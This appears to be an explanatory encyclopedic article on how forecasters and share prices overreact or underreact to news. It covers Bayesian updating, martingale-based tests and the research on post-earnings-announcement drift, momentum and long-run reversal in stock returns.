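# Overreaction and underreaction to news in markets and professional forecasts

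## What overreaction and underreaction mean, and how they are measured

People and markets overreact when they respond too strongly to new information, and underreact when they respond too weakly. A share price, an economist's inflation forecast or the odds on a football match can each change too much or too little when news arrives. By the mid-1960s psychologists were running laboratory tests of how people revise their beliefs, and by the end of that decade accounting researchers had noticed that share prices kept moving in the same direction after companies reported their earnings. A large change is not by itself evidence of error, since some news ought to halve a share price in a day. Anyone who calls a reaction too large needs a standard for the right one, and much of the research is about how to find such a standard or do without one.

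In this field, news means information that the forecaster did not already expect, so a company that reports exactly the profit everyone predicted has released hardly any news. The revision is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same quantity. Suppose a couple expect a new kitchen to cost £20,000, and then the builder finds damp under the floor. Kitchens with this kind of damp end up costing £24,000 on average, so the right revision is +£4,000. If the couple raise their estimate to £26,000, they have overreacted, because their forecast has moved further than the news warrants. If they raise it to £22,000, they have underreacted. Both terms compare a forecast with the average outcome over many similar cases, so a single bill cannot show whether the couple overreacted or underreacted. Even if their bill came to £27,000, the £26,000 estimate was still too high given what anyone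 knew when they made it.

### Bayes' rule

In the kitchen example, the right revision came from a record of similar jobs. When the relevant probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact revision. The new probability of a hypothesis equals its old probability times the probability of the news if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the news.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use an example that is easy to picture with bags of balls. In the red bag three balls in four are red, and in the blue bag three in four are blue. A coin toss picks the bag, so the probability of the red bag starts at 1/2. Someone then draws a red ball. The chance of having the red bag and drawing red was 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the chance of having the blue bag and drawing red was 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The new probability of the red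 bag is 3/8 divided by the total, 4/8, which is 3/4. If the ball goes back and a second draw is also red, the probability rises to 9/10.

The two red balls were equally good evidence, but the first raised the probability by 25 percentage points and the second by 15. Each ball tripled the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 9:1. Signal strength, meaning how far a piece of news should move someone who applies Bayes' rule, is therefore easier to measure by the change in odds than in percentage points.

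### No predictable direction

A well-formed probability cannot be expected, on average, to rise or fall. This is called the martingale property. For example, if a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 40% but expects to put it at 50% next week, she already has grounds for the higher figure and should give it now.

In the bag example, after one red ball the probability of the red bag is 3/4, and the chance that the next ball is red is 5/8. A red ball would raise the probability to 9/10, and a blue one would lower it to 1/2. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, the current probability. A rise is more likely than a fall, but a fall would be larger, so the expected change is zero.

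A sequence of correct forecasts can look like underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin describe a candidate who wins an election if he reaches polling day without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the probability that he wins is 1/8. It doubles with each week that passes without a gaffe, to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Someone who saw only that sequence might conclude that observers had been slow to take in good news, but each probability was correct because there was an even chance each week that it would fall to zero.

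Researchers have built several tests from the martingale property. One of the simplest, from *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on the reasoning of language models, regresses the change in a belief on the prior belief and checks whether the slope is zero, as it should be. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that, for a series of forecasts of one event, a martingale condition is equivalent to a strict kind of calibration. Calibration requires that things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

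Misreaction breaks the property in a way that depends on the direction of the error. Let the right move be w and the actual move be k × w. As the truth comes out, the forecast moves by a further (1 − k) × w on average. When k is below 1, this further move has the same sign as the first, and the forecast or price drifts, meaning it continues in the direction of the first reaction with no further news to explain it. When k is above 1, the further move has the opposite sign, and there is a reversal. The couple who said £22,000 will on average add another £2,000 as the work goes on, and the couple who said £26,000 will take £2,000 off. The final outcome differs from the forecast by the same average amount, so the first revision also predicts the forecast error. A price can also drift because an overreaction is still building, and a study that stops measuring before the reversal will misclassify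 it as underreaction.

### Regressing errors on revisions

The third symptom has become the standard test for surveys of forecasters. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, estimated an equation of this form:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + unpredictable remainder

The coefficient b is the error-on-revision slope. The forecast error is always the outcome minus the forecast, and reversing that order would flip the sign of b. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) explains how to interpret the sign. A positive slope indicates underreaction, because after upward revisions the outcome tends to come in above the forecast, so the forecast should have risen further. A negative slope indicates overreaction, because after upward revisions the outcome tends to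 fall short of the forecast. If the underreacting couple treated every discovery, good or bad, as they treated the damp, their slope would be 2,000/2,000, or +1. The overreacting couple's slope would be −2,000/6,000, or −1/3.

Under full-information rational expectations, every forecaster has all the available information and uses it correctly, so the slope should be zero. Economists had long tested this hypothesis by checking whether anything known at the time could predict the errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko pointed out that a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that works by luck. Their models of forecasters with imperfect information identify the revision in advance as the variable to use and also predict the sign of its coefficient. A non-zero slope can arise because forecasters lack information or because they misuse it. A consensus forecast (the mean or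 median of many people's forecasts) can show a positive slope even when every member reasons correctly from the limited information he or she has.

Random mistakes in the forecasts can also push b below zero, which looks like overreaction. If a forecaster types 3.5 for 2.5, the slip adds one point to the revision and takes one point off the error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for measurement error for this reason.

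### Movement and uncertainty

The regression requires outcomes that vary in size, and it works best for quantities such as inflation or profits. For the probability p of a yes-or-no event, Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that requires no knowledge of what the news was or how strong it was. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in p over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 1/2, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) over the same period. They show that for anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever process generates the news.

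To prove this, suppose the probability goes from p to q in one step. Movement minus uncertainty reduction is then (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). By the martingale property, the average value of q, given everything known when the probability was p, is p. The expression therefore averages zero at every step, and so does the sum over all steps. Movement is measured with squared changes because, if it were the sum of absolute changes, a correct forecaster whose probability wandered in very small steps could accumulate an arbitrarily large total.

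Once the event has happened or failed to happen, no uncertainty is left, so the expected movement over the whole history equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin check this with two tosses of a fair coin and the probability that both land heads, which begins at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, and movement is 5/16 either way. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

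Now consider a forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.6, and then to 1 when the event happens.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.04, or 16%, but this isn't evidence that the forecaster overreacted. The equality between them holds on average over all possible paths, and this is only one path. In the coin example, nobody makes a mistake, yet movement is well above the expected 3/16 in half of all histories and well below it in the other half.

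Extreme paths are an exception. A correct forecaster who starts at 1/2 has less than a 5% chance of a movement above 2.69, roughly nine times the total in the table, and Augenblick and Rabin suspect from numerical work that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. There is no corresponding cutoff at the low end. If a candidate's chance rises from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point, the movement is only 0.005, and a correct forecaster can produce this path in a long campaign where a gaffe is possible every day.

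If forecasters update correctly, luck averages out over a large set of forecasts, and the average gap between movement and uncertainty reduction should be close to zero. A standard test of a mean can check this, though as a rule of thumb the authors advise against relying on it until total movement in the data reaches at least 3. They applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Noise in the reported probabilities also raises the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, but in their simulation the noise needed to produce a 20% excess was implausibly large.

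The excess is easier to establish than to interpret. In the paper's models, overreaction produces too much movement and underreaction too little, but neglecting the starting probability also produces too much, and clinging to it can produce too little. The test measures a tendency to slide back towards 1/2, given by the formula (2p − 1)(p − q). This is always zero at p = 1/2, so a set of forecasts that all went from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass despite clearly violating the martingale property. People who miss a piece of news altogether also pass, since their beliefs are correct for somebody who never received it.

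The test also depends on probabilities having a fixed scale. Forecasts of a company's profit have no such scale, so large swings in them may be reasonable if the range of possible profits is wide enough. If the forecasts are reasonable, their expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's beliefs about profit, which surveys seldom record.

### Prices and the joint-hypothesis problem

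The usual benchmark for market prices is the efficient market. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defines it as a market in which prices always "fully reflect" the available information. *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* (Cochrane and Moskowitz) describes how competition produces this result. Traders who see a sign that an asset will be worth more later try to buy it today, and their bids raise the price until it reflects that information.

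An efficient share price need not be a martingale, and a predictable change in it need not be a misreaction. Shareholders expect payment for waiting and for bearing risk, so the price should rise on average. Only the part of the return above or below that fair payment should be unpredictable, and to isolate it a researcher must first say what the fair payment is. This is the joint-hypothesis problem. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to the first review, Fama (1991) wrote that market efficiency "per se is not testable". Every test of prices is also a test of the assumed fair return, and when the joint test fails, the data do not show whether the market was inefficient or the assumed return was wrong.

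Apparent underreaction can result from a wrong assumption about normal returns. Jaffe found in 1974 that outsiders could profit for up to eight months by copying company insiders' trades after those trades became public, which suggested that the market was slow to absorb the news. Seyhun reexamined the evidence in 1986 and found that insider buying was relatively more important in small firms and insider selling in large ones. Small firms' shares earned more on average than Jaffe's model of expected returns predicted, so the apparent underreaction seems to have been largely a mistake about what small firms' shares normally earn.

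An error in the assumed fair return matters less over a short window. A fair return of 10% a year is about 0.04% a trading day, so if a share jumps 5% on the day of an announcement, it hardly matters whether the right figure was 8% or 12%. But an error of eight points in the assumed annual return would be enough to create a 2% drift over three months. For this reason, Fama regarded studies of precisely dated events as the cleanest evidence on market efficiency, and he thought they mostly supported it. He conceded, however, that such studies measure the average response across firms, so overreactions to some announcements could cancel underreactions to others.

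### Why some benchmarks are better than others

The right reaction is easiest to determine in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the probabilities and can compute the correct answer. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that outside the laboratory both people's beliefs and the correct beliefs are often unobservable. But laboratory tasks are unfamiliar and the rewards are small.

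Professional forecasts state a belief that can be compared with the outcome some months later, so testing them requires no theory of fair returns. Researchers still have to choose which figures to use as the outcome, because statistical agencies revise them. Bordalo and colleagues use the first release, as the closest match to what forecasters knew. Short histories are a harder problem. Interest rates declined over the decades they studied, and the consensus forecast was systematically too high. That may reflect slow learning, but it is hard to tell from one long decline, which is close to a single observation.

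A bet on a match settles within hours, which leaves little room for disputes about fair returns, although quoted prices also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Options on a share index settle too, but investors pay extra for protection against a crash, and Augenblick and colleagues caution that the probabilities implied by option prices match a trader's beliefs only if the trader is indifferent to risk. Overreaction and underreaction are even harder to measure in shares, which have no settlement date when the price could be checked against a final value.

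Forecasts of events that may be decades away have no outcomes yet, so there are no forecast errors to use in a regression. A researcher can still test whether one revision predicts the next, which it should not under the martingale property, and can compare movement with uncertainty reduction so far. These tests can reveal flaws in how a forecaster updates, but they can't show that the forecasts are accurate, because a forecaster who updates correctly from a wrong model of the world will pass them.

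## Share prices after earnings announcements

Listed companies in the United States report their profits every quarter, on dates that newspapers and databases record. Fama thought that precisely dated news of this kind gave the cleanest evidence on market efficiency. Yet for decades share prices rose on the day of good profit news or fell on the day of bad news, then kept moving in the same direction for weeks. Researchers call this post-earnings-announcement drift, and they now disagree about whether it still exists.

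### How researchers measure the drift

Earnings per share are a company's profit divided by the number of its shares. The earnings surprise is the reported figure minus the expected one. Nobody has a record of what investors expected, so researchers use a forecast instead.

The simplest forecast is what the company earned in the same quarter a year earlier. This keeps predictable seasonal changes, such as a toy shop's higher Christmas earnings, from counting as surprises. Statisticians call a series for which this is the best forecast a seasonal random walk. A second method, which Foster tested in 1977, adds a fraction of the latest year-on-year change to this forecast, because a company that beats last year's figure in one quarter often does so again in the next. A third uses the median forecast of the analysts who follow the company.

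Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last spring and reports $1.12 this spring. Its winter earnings were 10 cents a share higher than a year earlier, and in the past about 40% of such a year-over-year change has carried over into the next quarter. Analysts expected $1.10.

| Forecast | Expected | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter last year | $1.00 | +12 cents |
| Same, plus four-tenths of the winter change | $1.04 | +8 cents |
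| Analysts' median | $1.10 | +2 cents |

An earnings surprise of 12 cents per share may be large for a water company and trivial for an airline. To make companies comparable, researchers divide the surprise by the share price or by the standard deviation of past forecast errors for that company. If that standard deviation is 8 cents, the standardized surprise is 1.5.

Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, divided companies into ten groups by earnings surprise, from the worst in group 1 to the best in group 10. They took the boundaries between groups from the previous quarter's surprises, because an investor who sees the first report of the season can't know how it will rank against later ones. For each day after the announcement, they calculated the abnormal return by subtracting the average return of companies of similar size from the share's return. They then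 added up the abnormal returns over 60 trading days, roughly the time until the next report. The textbook chapter *Post-earnings announcement drift* reproduces these steps in code.

If prices adjusted fully on the day of the announcement, later abnormal returns would average about zero in all ten groups. The difference in abnormal returns between group 10 and group 1 is what an investor would have earned, before costs, by buying shares in group 10 and selling borrowed shares in group 1.

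### The first sighting

Ball and Brown (1968) first documented the drift in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers*, while testing whether net income is useful to investors. Some theorists of the time argued that net income was meaningless because it adds together items measured under incompatible rules. Ball and Brown reasoned that if the number was useful, share prices should move with it.

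Ball and Brown (1968) studied the annual profits of 261 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1957 to 1965. They counted a report as good news if the company's profit was higher than predicted from its past relation to other companies' profits, and as bad news otherwise. They followed one dollar invested twelve months before each announcement, after removing the part of the return that came from the market as a whole. By the end of the announcement month, the dollar had become $1.071 in the good-news companies and $0.907 in the bad-news companies.

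An investor could have earned that gap only by knowing the profits a year in advance. About nine-tenths of it had already opened by the end of the month before the report, when the two figures were $1.060 and $0.914. By then investors had worked out most of the year's profit from other sources.

The drift after the announcement was small. With a simpler definition of news (earnings per share up or down on the previous year), the good-news companies gained another 0.3% in the two months after the announcement month, and the bad-news companies lost another 1.0%. Ball and Brown considered whether wrong announcement dates could explain the drift, but they had verified every date against the *Wall Street Journal*. They also tested whether investors were waiting to see other companies' results, but the drift remained when they dropped the companies that reported in January. They noted that nobody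 could have profited from it unless trading cost less than about 1%, and they judged the market unbiased to within trading costs.

Their method probably understated the drift. It used annual reports, which investors had largely anticipated, and sorted companies only by whether the news was good or bad, so a profit one cent above the forecast counted the same as a profit that had doubled.

Bernard and Thomas took quarterly reports from 1974 to 1986 by companies on the New York and American exchanges and sorted them into ten groups by earnings surprise. The top group's return exceeded the bottom group's by roughly 4.2% over 60 trading days, according to EventStudyTools' guide *Earnings Announcements*. The gap was positive in 41 of the 48 quarters from 1974 to 1985.

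### Why prices might move late

A second paper by Bernard and Thomas, *Evidence that stock prices do not fully reflect the implications* (1990), examined the three-day windows around companies' next few earnings announcements. These windows make up about 5% of trading days but contained some 25–30% of the drift, according to the encyclopedia article *Post–earnings-announcement drift*. This concentration suggests that investors were surprised again by news they could have foreseen. If they were only slow to digest the first report, there would be no particular reason for the drift to cluster around later ones.

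Investors can partly predict earnings surprises because successive surprises are related. When researchers measure surprises as year-on-year changes in earnings, a positive surprise tends to be followed by positive surprises in the next two quarters, has little relation to the third, and tends to be followed by a negative one in the fourth. Ball and Bartov (1995), in *The Earnings Event-Time Seasonal and the Calendar-Time Seasonal in Stock Returns*, write the pattern as (+, +, 0, −). The correlation is strongest at one quarter and fades over the next two.

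Two imaginary companies show how such a pattern can arise. One wins a contract that adds 10 cents a share to its earnings every quarter from this spring. The other sells a building this spring and books a one-time gain of 10 cents a share. Their earnings per share differ from those of the same quarter a year earlier as follows.

| Quarter | Contract | Building | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| This spring | +10 | +10 | +10 |
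| Summer | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Autumn | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Winter | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Next spring | 0 | −10 | −5 |

In real data, some contracts end after a quarter or two, which would shrink the later positive figures. The last row is negative because the changes are year-on-year, so a one-off gain this spring raises this year's change and lowers next year's by the same amount. If profits varied only by luck around a fixed average, year-on-year changes four quarters apart would have a correlation of exactly −1/2.

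Bernard and Thomas proposed that investors act as if earnings followed a seasonal random walk, expecting each quarter's earnings to match those of the same quarter a year earlier. If a company earns 10 cents more per share this spring than last spring, investors raise its share price but still expect its summer earnings to match last summer's. Summer earnings are on average 5 cents higher than the year before, which investors treat as fresh good news, so the price rises again. The following spring, investors expect earnings to match this spring's higher figure. On average, the company falls short and its share price drops.

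If this explanation is right, prices should rise around the next two announcements after good news, move little at the third and fall at the fourth, with the reverse pattern after bad news. Kettell, McInnis and Zhao (2022), in *Why Has PEAD Declined Over Time?*, report that Bernard and Thomas found that the signs and sizes of returns around later announcements matched the relation between current and future earnings changes. The fall at the fourth announcement is the most persuasive evidence, because a theory that investors are just slow to react would not predict it.

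The explanation is probably too strong in its pure form, in which investors ignore the correlation completely. Investors who had used the spring report to predict some of the summer's improvement would respond less to the summer report than investors who had not. Ball and Bartov (1996), in *How naive is the stock market's use of earnings information*, reexamined the same data and concluded that prices behave as though investors know the correct sign of the correlation at all four quarters, which rules out complete ignorance. Investors could still give the correlation too little weight, or researchers could have overestimated how well earnings predict returns.

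In an earlier paper, Ball and Bartov raised a different doubt, that some of the apparent naivety could be a calendar effect. Average share returns differ between weekdays, and a company's current earnings partly predict the weekday of its next report, in the same (+, +, 0, −) pattern.

In *Earnings Autocorrelation and the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (2023), Fink, Palan and Theissen ran a laboratory market and told participants the exact process that generated the earnings of the shares they traded. In one version earnings rose or fell by a fixed amount with equal probability, so each surprise carried no information about the next, but prices still drifted after announcements. The drift was stronger in the other version, where surprises were positively correlated. In both versions prices moved too little after the news, and the later drift made up only part of the shortfall.

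Neglected correlation, Bernard and Thomas's mechanism, makes the drift larger, but it can't be the whole cause if drift also appears without any correlation to neglect, as the laboratory result suggests. Inattention may explain part of the rest, and separate evidence for it comes from earnings reports released on Fridays or on days when many companies report.

### Risk and trading costs

Bernard and Thomas (1989) considered whether the gap in returns after good and bad earnings news reflects a delayed price response or a risk premium. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, because a high return after good news could be fair compensation for holding a riskier share. But the premium would have to be enormous. A gap of 4.2% in 60 trading days is about 17% a year, so the fair annual return on the companies with the best news would have to be about 17 percentage points higher than on those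 with the worst.

Investments that earn a risk premium also tend to lose money in bad times. EventStudyTools reports that the gap between the groups was positive in 11 of the 16 quarters in which the market fell, which by subtraction means it was positive in 30 of the 32 others. The strategy therefore did somewhat worse in falling markets, so market risk may explain a little of the drift. In their literature review, Fink and colleagues conclude that the measured changes in market exposure around announcements are too small to explain it. Their own laboratory market contained no risk that participants as a group had to bear, so the drift there can't have been compensation for such risk. Even Fama, who usually defended efficient markets, called the drift "an anomaly above suspicion" in 1998.

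Trading costs are a better supported explanation, at least for why the drift lasted. Bernard and Thomas found that the profits might not cover what a small investor would pay to buy and later sell. In *Liquidity and post earnings announcement drift*, Chordia, Goyal and colleagues split companies by how easily their shares trade. Buying shares with good earnings surprises and selling those with bad ones earned 0.04% a month among the most liquid shares and 2.43% among the least liquid. They estimated that trading costs would take 70–100% of these profits. Other researchers have found profits that remain after costs. In the laboratory, participants who accepted the prices on offer would have lost their gains to the difference between buying and selling prices, while those who posted their own prices and waited would have made money.

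Some economists argue that trading costs can create the drift. They say informed traders push the price towards its proper level but stop once the remaining gap is smaller than the cost of trading. That could leave a price too low after good news. But it would not explain the fall in price that Bernard and Thomas found around the fourth announcement after the good news, so trading costs do not replace the earnings explanation.

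### Has the drift disappeared?

In *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, Martineau (2022) studied a main sample of 312,462 earnings announcements made from 1984 to 2019 by companies with at least one analyst forecast. He found that since 2006, earnings surprises relative to analyst forecasts have not positively predicted returns over the following 60 days, except among the smallest companies.

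Microcaps are companies in the smallest fifth by market value, based on cut-offs from the New York Stock Exchange. Because many small companies trade on other exchanges, microcaps account for about 61% of American stocks, though they make up only about 3% of total market value. Among microcaps, the drift after analyst surprises lasted until 2016.

Martineau also found that, for companies larger than microcaps, announcement-day prices were about six times as responsive to an earnings surprise in 2016–2019 as in 1984–1990. For microcaps, they were about three times as responsive. Prices moved less before announcements too, so more of the adjustment took place on the day itself.

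His results depend on how he measures the earnings surprise. When he used the change from the same quarter a year earlier, he could include nearly twice as many reports, and microcap prices still drifted, though for no more than five days. For larger companies, that measure predicted later returns only before 1990. He argues that the year-on-year change is noisy and that the extra companies are mostly microcaps that no analyst follows. An ordinary regression weights every announcement equally, so the volatile returns of microcaps can dominate the result.

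Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 nonetheless report that drift persists. Dickerson, Julliard and Mueller compared about 18 quadrillion combinations of factors, which are trading strategies whose returns help to explain the returns on other assets, and concluded that earnings drift remains a major factor in shares and corporate bonds. Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang studied how news spreads through social networks and found that drift was weaker where people were better connected. Their t-statistic for drift, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, was around 14, and researchers usually treat about 2 as enough to rule out chance.

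Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor at UCLA, responded to both in a working paper the same year, described in *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*, an article in his business school's UCLA Anderson Review. He rebuilt the earnings factor that Dickerson and his co-authors had used, with American data from February 2001 to December 2024. Its t-statistic was 2.18 with all stocks included and 1.43 without microcaps. He also argues that the result of Hirshleifer and his co-authors weakens with proper controls for company size, and that the effect they attribute to social connections may be due to size.

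Both 2.18 and 1.43 are close to the threshold, so the drop is less dramatic than it sounds. A value of 1.43 could occur if the drift were zero or if it were small and positive. The factor also sorts companies by how their share prices moved around the announcement, so it can pick up news that the profit figure leaves out, such as a warning about next year. Fink and colleagues mention work by Meursault and co-authors that measures surprise from the text of announcements and finds strong drift in 2008–2019. Martineau's case is therefore strongest for the classic version, in which researchers sort larger companies by how reported profit compares with analysts' forecasts.

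An average near zero could also result from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Vamossy (2025), in *Retail Investor Horizon and Earnings Announcements*, studied 104,919 announcements between 2010 and 2021 using StockTwits, a social network where many private investors state how long they usually hold a share. He classed a share as long-horizon if more than half of the people who had posted about the company in the 90 days before the announcement were long-term holders. Long-horizon shares reacted more strongly at first and then earned 2.08 percentage points more than short-horizon shares over days 2 to 75. Vamossy interprets this as underreaction in long-horizon shares. He finds signs of overreaction in short-horizon shares, since cheerful posts before the announcement tended to precede weaker returns afterwards.

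The evidence for underreaction is weaker. Drift means that prices keep rising after good news and keep falling after bad news, so higher average returns alone don't establish it. In the raw data, long-horizon shares lagged their benchmarks by 1.2% over those days and short-horizon shares lagged theirs by 4.0%, so much of the difference comes from the short-horizon group's poor returns. Long-horizon companies are also smaller on average and have fewer analysts, and such companies would be expected to show more drift anyway. Vamossy controls for company characteristics, but people choose which shares to discuss, and whatever attracts patient investors to a company may also affect how its price behaves.

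### What traders corrected

Martineau finds that the first reaction grew and that the drift vanished earlier where trading was cheap, as we would expect if traders removed the drift by exploiting it. The UCLA article links the change to the switch from fractions of a dollar to decimal prices around 2001, which made electronic trading more precise, and to new regulation in 2005 that sped up high-frequency trading. Martineau adds that the firms now quoting prices are mostly fast automated traders, who can change their quotes when news arrives without waiting for anyone to trade.

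Publication alone did little to stop the drift. Larger companies' share prices were still drifting more than three decades after Ball and Brown's paper, and more than a decade after Bernard and Thomas explained how to predict the drift. Correcting the error seems to have required traders who knew about it and could trade on it cheaply, thousands of times a year.

Kettell and colleagues offer a different explanation of the decline, that earnings surprises became less persistent. They sorted companies by year-on-year earnings changes from 1974 to 2020 and found that the drift shrank until, after 2017, it was indistinguishable from zero. Over the same decades, a company in the top group one quarter became less likely to be there again the next. The paper cites several possible reasons for this, including riskier companies joining the stock market and more one-off items in the accounts. The drift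 could therefore have shrunk even if investors still ignored the link between quarters, because ignoring it would have been a smaller mistake.

When Kettell and colleagues allowed for this change, the downward trend in the drift shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Measures of arbitrage, such as short selling and options trading, explained less of the decline. They acknowledge that such trading is hard to measure, so its role may be understated. But they also found that drift in the first few days after a report had grown stronger over time, and that the decline came later in the quarter, when news about the next report tends to arrive. More competition among traders should have shrunk the early drift as well.

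Faster trading and less persistent earnings may both have contributed to the disappearance of the drift in share prices after earnings announcements. If earnings become more persistent again, the drift should return if investors still underestimate how long good and bad results last, but not if fast traders now put the full value of a surprise into the price on the day of the announcement.

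## Past winners and past losers in the stock market

Research on earnings drift starts with news that can be dated and measured. Other researchers have looked for misreaction in share prices alone, by ranking companies on their past returns and following the best and worst performers. They found two patterns that seem to conflict. For up to a year, shares that had done well over the past few months tended to keep beating those that had done badly, which is called momentum. Over several years, past losers beat past winners, which is called long-run reversal.

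### Ranking on three years

Psychologists had found in laboratory experiments that people revising their beliefs give too much weight to recent information and too little to what they knew before. In *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, De Bondt and Thaler (1985) tested whether this also happens in markets. If investors do the same, share prices will overshoot, and past returns alone should predict the correction. This overreaction hypothesis implies that extreme price moves will reverse, and that more extreme moves will reverse by more.

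De Bondt and Thaler used monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982. They calculated each share's excess return for each month by subtracting the average return of all shares. They added up each share's excess returns over the three years to December 1932 and ranked the shares by the total. The top 35 became the winner portfolio and the bottom 35 the loser portfolio. They tracked the average excess return of each portfolio for the next 36 months. They repeated this every three years until December 1977 and averaged the results of the 16 rounds.

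After three years, the losers had beaten the market by 19.6% on average and the winners had trailed it by 5.0%. The gap of 24.6 percentage points had a t-statistic of 2.20, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. As the overreaction hypothesis predicts, reversals were larger when the portfolios contained more extreme winners and losers. Ranking stocks by a single year of returns produced no reversal.

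About 21 of the 25 points came in three of the 36 months, all of them Januaries. Each round started in January, and the gap widened by 10.5 points in that first month, 4.9 points in the second January and 5.3 points in the third. De Bondt and Thaler found that losers were still making unusually large January gains five years after the ranking, and that these gains were much larger than the year-end falls before them. Both findings count against the common explanation that people sell fallen shares in December to claim a tax loss and prices rebound when the selling stops. They admitted that they had no adequate explanation, and the overreaction hypothesis gives no reason why investors should correct their mistakes mainly in January.

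### Ranking on six months

Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, noticed that many fund managers bought shares that had recently risen, the opposite of what this research seemed to recommend, and appeared to do well. The managers looked at price changes over 3 to 12 months, whereas academics had mostly studied periods of a month or less, or of three years or more.

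Jegadeesh and Titman studied shares on the New York and American exchanges from 1965 to 1989. In their main test, they ranked shares at the start of each month by return over the previous six months and divided them into ten equal groups. The strategy bought the top tenth, sold borrowed shares in the bottom tenth, and held both positions for six months. A new portfolio began every month, so the strategy held six at a time and replaced a sixth of its positions monthly.

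The winners earned 1.74% a month and the losers 0.79%, a difference of 0.95 percentage points. Jegadeesh and Titman also tried every combination of ranking and holding periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and all 16 made money before trading costs. Winners chosen on six-month returns outperformed losers for about a year, building a cumulative gap of 9.5%. The gap then shrank to about 4% by the end of the third year, though this decline was measured too imprecisely to rule out chance.

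Chance could also have produced the original profit if enough researchers were testing trading rules on the same data. Jegadeesh and Titman (1999) quantified this risk in a sequel, *Profitability of Momentum Strategies*. The six-month strategy had a t-statistic of 3.07. If the strategy had no true effect, a single test would produce a value that high about 0.1% of the time, but the best of 100 independent tests would reach it about 10% of the time. They therefore reran the strategy on new data from 1990 to 1997, excluding shares priced below $5. Winners beat losers by 1.01% a month, close to the 1.11% in the earlier period with the same exclusion.

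### How both patterns fit on one time line

The 1999 paper also followed the portfolios for five years after the ranking, using data from 1965 to 1997. The table gives the average monthly return on winners minus that on losers.

| Year after ranking | Winners minus losers, per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.93% |
| 2 | −0.14% |
| 3 | −0.10% |
| 4 | −0.29% |
| 5 | −0.39% |

The cumulative gap in returns between past winners and past losers reached 11% after twelve months but fell to 0.79% after sixty, erasing almost all of the first year's momentum profit.

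De Bondt and Thaler's results also show slight momentum. Their loser portfolio led the winners by 10.5 points after the first January but by only 5.4 points in December, so winners regained about 5 points between February and December. The losers pulled away again over the next two years. A strategy that ranks stocks on three years of returns and holds them for three therefore captures mostly reversal.

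The time line is also evidence against a rival explanation of momentum. Conrad and Kaul argued in 1998 that some shares always earn more than others, and so turn up among both past and future winners. If this fully explained momentum, the winners' lead would keep growing by about 1% a month indefinitely, reaching about 60% after five years.

Conrad and Kaul had supported their argument with a simulation that shuffled each share's monthly returns. Shuffling should destroy any momentum, but the strategy still appeared to make money. Jegadeesh and Titman traced this to the simulation drawing months with replacement, which allowed one extraordinary month to appear in both the ranking period and the holding period. When they drew each month only once, the simulated profit fell to about 0.5% of the real one.

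Reversal was less dependable than momentum. For 1965–1981, the cumulative return gap between past winners and past losers went from 11.3% after one year to −5.8% after five. For 1982–1997, it fell only from 10.7% to 7.6%. If momentum were simply the early stage of an overreaction, two periods with similar momentum should have had similar reversals.

### Risk, small shares and trading prices

A company that has lost much of its value may become a riskier investment, and its shareholders would then deserve a higher return. Suppose a company has assets worth £100 million and debts of £50 million, which leaves £50 million for shareholders. A 10% change in the value of the assets changes the shareholders' stake by 20%. If the assets fall to £60 million, the stake is only £10 million, and a 10% change in the assets changes it by 60%.

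De Bondt and Thaler checked for risk using beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The winners had an average beta of 1.37 and the losers 1.03, so the losers appeared safer. But they estimated beta over the five years before they formed the portfolios, which would miss much of the extra risk that losers took on as they fell. Several critics argued that changing risk and the small size of many losers could explain the reversal.

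Changing risk does not explain momentum so easily. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) estimated the strategy's beta for each month after the ranking and found that it started slightly negative and rose towards zero. Beta would have had to fall to explain high returns in the first year and low ones later.

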